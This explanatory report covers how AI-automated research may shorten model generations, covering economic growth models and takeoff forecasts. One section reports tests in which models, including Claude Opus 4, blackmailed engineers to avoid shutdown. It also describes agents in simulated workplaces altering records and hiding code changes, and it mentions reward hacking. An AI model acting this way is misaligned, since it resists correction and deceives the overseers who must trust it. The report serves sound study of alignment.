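# How automated AI research shortens development cycles, and how many that leaves for alignment work

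## What is a development cycle, and why does alignment research depend on the number of them?

AI companies build their most capable systems, known as frontier models, in successive rounds called development cycles, or model generations. In each cycle, a company designs, trains, tests and deploys a new model, and the cycle ends when a successor takes over. The generation interval is the calendar time from one generation to the next. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and if they come to do most of it, progress that once took years could take months.

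Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and to find where they do not. Much of it requires studying real models. In each alignment iteration, researchers see how a model misbehaves, change how they train it, and check whether the change worked. Shorter development cycles would leave less time for these iterations within each generation of models, and perhaps fewer generations before AI systems become able to do serious damage.

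### What happens in one cycle

A cycle starts with research on small models, because no company can afford to try every idea at full size. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide this work between two roles in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Engineering takes many hours, while the scientists' work depends more on judgement. Both roles also need computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats it as a separate input from labour in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), because researchers need chips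 to test their ideas. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from the final training run.

In the next stage, the large training run, the company uses the methods that worked at small scale to train a full-sized network on an enormous amount of text and other data. This occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and computing time accounts for most of the stage. Staff mostly monitor the run and fix what breaks, and AI can make the fixes much faster. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Such a job normally takes two to three days, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Claude's work saved labour but did not make the chips run faster.

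The run produces a base model, which predicts text well but has no settled way of dealing with people. Post-training gives it one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in Anthropic's alignment training. The base model trains on further documents, then on sample conversations, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. All of this uses computing time, but the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the examples and the scores, so somebody has to decide what good behaviour looks like. AI helps produce the training material in bulk. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop was using in-house AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself.

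Testing overlaps with post-training and continues after it. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which Anthropic published alongside one of its smaller models, describes tests of the model's safeguards, its alignment, and its safety when it acts as an agent with tools. Anthropic also checked for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and ran the evaluations that its own policy on dangerous capabilities requires. Software can run most such tests, but it takes human judgement to decide whether a strange transcript reveals a real tendency and whether the tests covered the right situations.

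Companies then use the model internally, often before releasing it, and their researchers use it to build the next one. Most of the researchers asked by the news site Transformer for its 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Toner and colleagues warn that faster research could widen this gap. Release, the last stage, needs little further research, but it exposes the model to far more people and situations than any test can.

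Automation shortens some parts of a cycle more than others. By Anthropic's account, writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they still use compute. People still choose the problems, decide which results to trust, and recognise when an approach has reached a dead end. They also review code, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. So a cycle in which AI does nearly all the labour could still take quite a while, because experiments take time to run and people take time to judge and review the work.

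### Why alignment work goes by iteration

A failure in Anthropic's models shows how the loop works in practice. In 2025 the company tested AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, engineers planned to shut the model down, and the model had the means to blackmail them. Models from many developers blackmailed the engineers. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, did so in up to 96% of the tests, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues.

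Training might have accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, or the misbehaviour might have come from the base model, with post-training too weak to remove it. The evidence favoured the second explanation. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment post-training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were playing a science-fiction role instead of the character that safety training gave it. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough while people mainly chatted with the models but was no longer enough once the models began to act on their own.

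Kutasov and colleagues then tried several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same family as Opus 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists temptations much like those in the test. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the transcripts so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked as well with a small fraction of the text. This model also did better on a broader audit for misaligned behaviour, where training on near-copies of the test had not helped.

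Anthropic then trained two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and blackmail almost disappeared. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations far from its training, much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. Anthropic had largely fixed the specific behavior in one generation and made progress on the broader problem in the next, within about six months of Opus 4. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic changed many other things in its training over the same period, so these results don't show how much each method contributed.

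The episode involved two kinds of repetition, which run at different speeds. Trying a new dataset on an existing model is fairly quick, and Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants, using short fine-tuning runs to make iteration easier. Learning whether a fix still works in a more capable model, with new training and new uses, takes a new generation of models. New generations also bring failures that nobody anticipated. In later work, Anthropic ran AI agents through simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a stand-in for a human. Developers can measure each of these failures and build safeguards against it, which begins another cycle.

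The main objection is that success on weaker models may not carry over to the first model able to do great harm. Iteration works while failures are mild enough to learn from, and a failure in that model might leave nobody able to correct the next one. Anthropic grants part of this, saying that its models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, that its methods may not keep working as models improve, and that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic action by Claude. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test is a further worry, because it removed the visible sign of a problem but left much of the problem in place. More, smaller steps between models would weaken the objection without answering it, since the last harmless model would differ less from the first dangerous one.

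### What automation changes

To talk about the size of a step, researchers need some measure of how far one generation advances on another. A common choice is effective compute. Cotra defines it as training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, times the "compute multipliers" that better algorithms provide:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

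Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25, using algorithms improved over the year. From earlier results, the company works out that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, about 3.3 times as many as the new algorithms used. Measured in 2025 terms, effective compute therefore rose tenfold, by a factor of 3 from more computation and 3.3 from better algorithms.

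The two factors are not fully separate, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Davidson supposes that if the company tried its 2026 algorithms with only the 2025 amount of computation, the saving might be 2.5 times. This dependence matters for automation, since AI researchers can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chips and data centres. It also matters for alignment whether a tenfold rise in effective compute comes as one big jump or as several modest releases, because several releases give researchers more models to learn from on the way to the same capability.

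AI research automation is the growing delegation of AI research to AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, describes it in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 under the name "AI R&D automation". Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Recursive self-improvement is the full automation of this process, with no need for human intervention. Anthropic uses the term similarly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without help.

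Development cycles could shorten long before AI research is fully automated. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people who focus on choosing them while Claude does the rest will each direct far more work than before, and that this is enough for the gains to compound. AISI describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI. It also sees reasons why progress could slow down. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends largely on how much added research effort improves algorithms, and experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about this. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same evidence differently.

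AISI is concerned that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. The institute adds that each generation of models shapes the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. A flaw that researchers miss in one model could then affect the next. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop suggested that AI agents with unwanted goals could direct automated research towards those goals, a possibility that Toner and colleagues call speculative. Under those conditions, an alignment team would want more time with each model but might have less.

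Cotra reports that, by METR's measurements, capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Faster progress does not necessarily mean shorter development cycles and more model generations, because a company could instead use the extra speed to make each model a bigger step.

The number of alignment iterations researchers can complete per model generation depends on whether those iterations speed up as much as the development cycle does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new generation arrives every six months and an alignment iteration takes three, so researchers get two iterations per generation. If the generation interval falls to two months and the iteration also speeds up threefold, to one month, they still get two. If the iteration still takes three months, the successor is in use before researchers have finished testing a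 single change on the current model. Better tools for AI research could help alignment teams as well, and in the blackmail case Claude drafted and rewrote the training conversations that worked best. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, caution that the existing data, which come mainly from capability benchmarks, may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

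## How does AI that does AI research speed up its own improvement?

Better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but this research has diminishing returns because each improvement uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Economists weigh the two effects with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis of AI research from this model.

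### The growth equation

The model comes down to one equation (leaving out a constant that only sets the unit of time):

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A stands for the quality of AI software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else that makes AI better apart from more chips. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and E is research effort, the amount of research being done at a given moment. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort produces only about 1.5 times as much progress, because people duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the percentage gain once software is four times as good.

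Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ × A^(−β)

As long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. With a fixed staff, A^(−β) shrinks as A rises, so growth slows. This fits what Cunningham and colleagues report about industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

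Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research, either by running twice as many AI researchers or by running better ones. E then rises in proportion to A, so A can take its place in the equation (∝ means "is proportional to"):

growth rate ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate climbs as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the returns to software research. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

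A small difference in λ can greatly change how long software improvement takes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that software first doubles in quality in four months, and each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so the tenth takes about 2.1 months. All ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 30 months, compared with 40 if every doubling took four months. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The tenth then takes about 7.5 months, and all ten take about 56.

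In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to a finite total of about 60 months, at which point the equation gives infinitely good software. Nobody expects this, because software can only get so much out of a fixed stock of chips, and r must fall towards zero as software nears that limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a modelling paper from the research organisation Forethought, accounts for this by lowering r a little at every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling.

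The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but λ also affects how sharply. If r is 1.2 and researchers lose nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1), each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, instead of 7%. Forecasters who agree about r can therefore still predict quite different rates of progress.

### What past progress implies about r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r more concretely as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They illustrate it with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. After one researcher writes two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months,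 so progress keeps slowing. But if the number of papers rises only by half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then about one, so progress speeds up. The dividing line between the two cases is when the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, which corresponds to r = 1.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed.

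Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate r. Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, and in that case

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

Both growth rates are measurable, at least roughly, from the period when people did the work.

The best evidence that Eth and Davidson found comes from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It approximated research effort by counting researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that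 solve logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems. These estimates are less relevant to today's AI because the chess, linear programming and logic programs did not use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs, not how much computation.

Even the image-recognition estimate fits imperfectly. It concerns the computation used to train a system, while the feedback loop depends partly on how much computation a finished system needs to run. OpenAI found that training and running efficiency improved at similar rates in image recognition, which makes this mismatch somewhat less worrying. An author count is also a crude measure of effort, since it ignores changes in the average author's ability.

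Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement. Refinements made after the main training run, such as better tools and fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training algorithms and might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software progress also makes models able to do new things, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, and that might double r again. This brought their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power was also growing throughout the historical data. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips, which allowed more and bigger experiments. Larger computers also made new easy ideas available at each new scale, which would stop happening with a fixed stock of chips.

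The final range has 1 in the middle, and the corrections in either direction are as large as the quantity they correct, so the estimate makes an explosion plausible without making it likely. Forethought's later paper gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially.

Progress could start fast even with an r below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress fades.

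### When research needs chips as well as labour

The equation so far counts only thinking as research effort. But researchers also need chips to test ideas, and a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without additional chips. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

A common assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists have long used for combining labour and capital:

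E = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is labour, here the work of AI researchers, and C is research compute. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour, so 1% more labour raises research effort by α%. When C stays fixed and L rises in proportion to A, effort rises only as A^α, so the growth rate varies as A^(αλ−β). Progress now accelerates only if αλ/β exceeds 1. In the earlier accelerating example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Giving labour and compute equal weight lowers the return from 1.2 to 0.6, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time. With these values of λ and β, progress would accelerate only if α were above 0.83. Forethought uses this form, and its median of 1.2 already allows for the compute limit and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

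Cobb-Douglas is still a fairly generous assumption, since more labour always helps at an undiminished percentage rate. Economists use a more general formula to relax it:

E = [α × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They are good substitutes when σ is above 1, and complements, each of little use without the other, when it is below 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with both inputs weighted equally and starting at 1.

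| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| σ = 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

If extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, a thousandfold increase in researchers can't achieve much more than a tenfold increase, because they run out of experiments. Once research effort levels off, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, as it would with a fixed human staff.

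Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for acceleration. If σ is above 1, compute stops being a limit in the long run and the condition is again λ > β. If σ equals 1, the condition also depends on labour's weight, as in the Cobb-Douglas example. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed human staff would then already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The value of σ therefore matters at least as much as r.

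Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using the spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of the two for the research they want done. The more easily a company can swap researchers for compute, the more it will shift towards compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The strength of that response is σ. In 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, well into the range where labour can easily replace compute.

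But a researcher in 2024 might need far more compute than one in 2016 to learn anything useful, because the models are much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, dividing a company's research compute by the size of its main training runs. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

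The estimates differ because the two versions imply opposite price trends. Over the period, companies spent a falling share of their research budgets on wages and a rising share on compute. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, so its rising share means that companies bought a great deal more of it, as they would if compute and researchers were good substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If compute is counted in experiments, the rising share means that companies kept paying for something they could not do without.

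There are reasons to distrust both estimates. The first has better compute data, but if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result, and it changed completely. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates would be distorted. The near-frontier estimate would be affected most, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues instead cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

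Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other ways of calculating prices. The near-frontier estimate never rose far above zero. The raw-compute estimate mostly stayed above 1, but one alternative calculation of compute prices lowered it to 0.89, just within the range for complements. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, which seems a little generous because the conclusion changes when the estimate falls below 1.

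The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. Eth and Davidson are optimistic. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop experiments as soon as the answer is clear, and turn to work that needs little compute, such as prompting and tool design.

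Whitfill and Wu's answer to the first point is that better algorithms make the frontier model more powerful by the same proportion as they reduce the compute each test needs, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Extrapolating from small tests helps, but a fixed skill at it raises the number of useful experiments only once. To keep raising that number, AI would have to get steadily better at drawing conclusions from ever smaller tests. AI might manage this, but spending data from before 2025 can hardly show that it would.

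### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

Estimates of r usually combine every kind of software improvement into a single number. This implies that enough weak researchers could replace one very good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

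Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, treats research as a range of tasks, all of them necessary, and separates two ways in which AI can improve. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work a unit of compute produces on those tasks, and it includes doing the same task better. Each has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without more chips or people:

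efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1−σ) × growth rate of research effort]

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

Progress in efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, or the reverse, so the slower of the two limits the pace of research. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, AI finishes its own tasks almost immediately, and research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If capability improves quickly while efficiency lags, AI can do nearly everything, but the same limited supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

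Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns by comparing growth in efficiency of about 2.5 times a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4 times. The ratio of the growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold. Capability returns were harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of this growth to software. He calculated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gave an estimate of 3.45 for the capability returns.

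The capability figure depends on METR's 96 tasks having roughly the same spread of lengths as real AI research, and on length being what makes a task hard for AI. It could be far off, as Tadepalli's interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible range of every input, in 49% of cases both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect what people have published. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is probably the more reliable finding.

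Sources disagree most about efficiency. One estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance, implies a gain of about 3.2 times a year. Another, which excludes improvements that help only in very large training runs, puts the gain at less than 10% a year. If the low figure is right, the efficiency returns would be around 0.1, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would quickly die out.

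Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt the low figure. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. Researchers limited to a fixed amount of compute would have good reason to look for ideas that work within it, as university laboratories already do.

Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, so his results cannot settle the question that Whitfill and Wu left open. He also assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, and he counts AI with better research judgement than any human only as more efficient at that task. Both choices make the model more useful for the current period of partial automation than for what might follow it.

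### How strong the loop is at present

Cunningham and colleagues also set out a condition for partial automation, and theirs can be checked against the AI of today. They call the outcome self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI is enough to keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It requires

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

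Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The returns to research term is r. The simple growth equation omits the other two terms because it assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does, which makes their product exactly 1. While AI does only part of the research, the product could be much lower.

They set the returns to research at 1, on the grounds that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A 1% increase in effective compute has historically added about 0.065 points to that score. They calculate from these figures that each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

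They then compared this with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three terms roughly 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have taken a speed-up of more than nine times.

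The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their own speed-up, and when people work faster but experiments still need chips, total research effort rises by a smaller proportion. The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was growing, so the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software as a whole, including the gains from later stages of training, improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, using that estimate in their formula raises the returns to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which the 9% would exceed. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research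 compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Even if the condition were met, it might not hold for long. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's computing power, and AI finds ways to speed up only one of them. If that process came to need almost no computing power, the whole would still be at most twice as efficient. METR saw something similar in 2026, when it had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early on, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the problems it is good at and slows again when the remaining ones limit it.

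## How much faster do the published models say progress would go?

If r is above 1, progress would accelerate. Forecasting how many years of progress would fit into one also requires estimates of how fast progress goes at the start and where it stops. Most published forecasts measure progress in years at the recent rate, so a progress speed-up of 3 means that one year brings what used to take three.

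### Forecasts from the growth equation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built the most detailed of these forecasts for Forethought. It starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company. A company could reach that point with a few slow AI researchers or with millions of fast ones, so they define it as 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The forecast then assumes that the stock of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses to check safety or to work out what the systems have built. These two simplifications have opposite effects, because more chips would speed progress up and pauses would slow it down.

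The first uncertain input is the initial speed-up. Nine hundred times the labour gives far less than 900 times the progress, because experiments still need chips. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers' estimates for this scenario averaged a fivefold speed-up in overall progress. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to chips, so it doubles this to 10 for software alone. The growth equation gives 15 if labour and compute carry equal weight and λ is 0.6, because thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. It set the median below most of its estimates because weaker AI would probably have found the easy improvements before full automation arrived.

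The second input is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. In the median case, it starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 once software is a sixth of the way to its limit.

That distance is the third input, which Forethought estimates by comparison with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. If the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, give or take a factor of 100. Software could also become more efficient than human learning, because the brain sees very little data for its size, its signals travel slowly, and even an AI researcher spends most of life learning things unrelated to AI. Forethought guessed the effect of each limitation and concluded that software could improve by a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10. The total room for improvement is then a factor of 10^6 to 10^16.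 Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. Forethought is least confident in this input.

The simulation draws values at random from these ranges and projects software progress. In 57% of runs, at least three years of progress fit into one year, and in 18%, at least ten years do. In 41% of runs, three years of progress fit into four months. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model.

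The well-known 60% figure depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which is researchers' guess at what 900 times as much labour would achieve. With chips fixed, three years of overall progress in one year require software to improve six times as fast as before. About 60% of Forethought's assumed range for the initial speed-up lies above 6 (the range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale). So if progress kept its starting speed and r had no effect, the chance of three years of progress in one would be about 60%, close to the simulation's 57%. The feedback loop matters more for the extreme results. Without it, ten years of progress in one would need a starting speed-up of 20 and at least ten years of room, which happens in about 10% of draws, against 18% in the simulation.

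Forethought also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, although one would expect a smaller explosion after the easy improvements had already been made. Forethought attributes the rise to the higher r and the greater distance to the limits that it used in that version.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from the same growth equation and reach high speeds by another route. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Davidson and Eth. Their calculation assumes full automation but no initial jump, so software first doubles in 4.5 months, as it does now. They average estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software then raises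 the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of software progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But if chips supply half of overall progress and their number stays fixed, overall progress would be five times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about ten weeks.

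Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 is not far from Forethought's 1.2, but progress accelerates much more in their model. In Forethought's median case, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last, and progress would need about 66 doublings to become ten times as fast. The difference comes from λ, which Chan and colleagues don't reduce for limited compute. Their λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually put λ at 1 or less. This high λ is the weakest part of the calculation. The 90% interval for r also extends below 1 in two of the three fields.

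### Forecasts from milestones

Another way to forecast is to estimate how long each step between today's AI and superintelligence would take. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did this in *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. For each later step, they estimated how long people would need without AI's help and how much AI would speed up software research by then.

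| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding, faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
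| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The first step, for example, would take four years at human speed, almost ten months at 5 times that speed, and two months at 25 times. In the simulation, the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 times during the step, so the step takes about four months.

Most of the inputs are guesses, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say. For the 25-fold estimate, they first informally polled six AI safety researchers, who thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow them to 60% of their usual speed. They lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, and calculated that people thinking 30 times as fast with the same chips would make progress about 7 times as fast. They then added guesses for more researchers, higher skill and less variety of thought. They got from 25 to 250 by asking eight acquaintances who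 had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best.

The human-only times are weaker still, because a small change in one guess causes a larger change in later estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company, and five more to match the best one. That increases total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the next gap as twice as large, so effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the five years were ten, the next gap would take 60. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Three professional forecasters they consulted expected the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher to take a year, not the four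 months in the simulation.

The two have since replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates progress from the present through full automation, with experiments competing for a growing supply of chips. In the first stage, AI automates coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In the third, it improves itself without human help. Better research taste alone can accelerate progress if taste improves faster than good ideas run out. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves, so the doublings slow down unless more chips or better coding help. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

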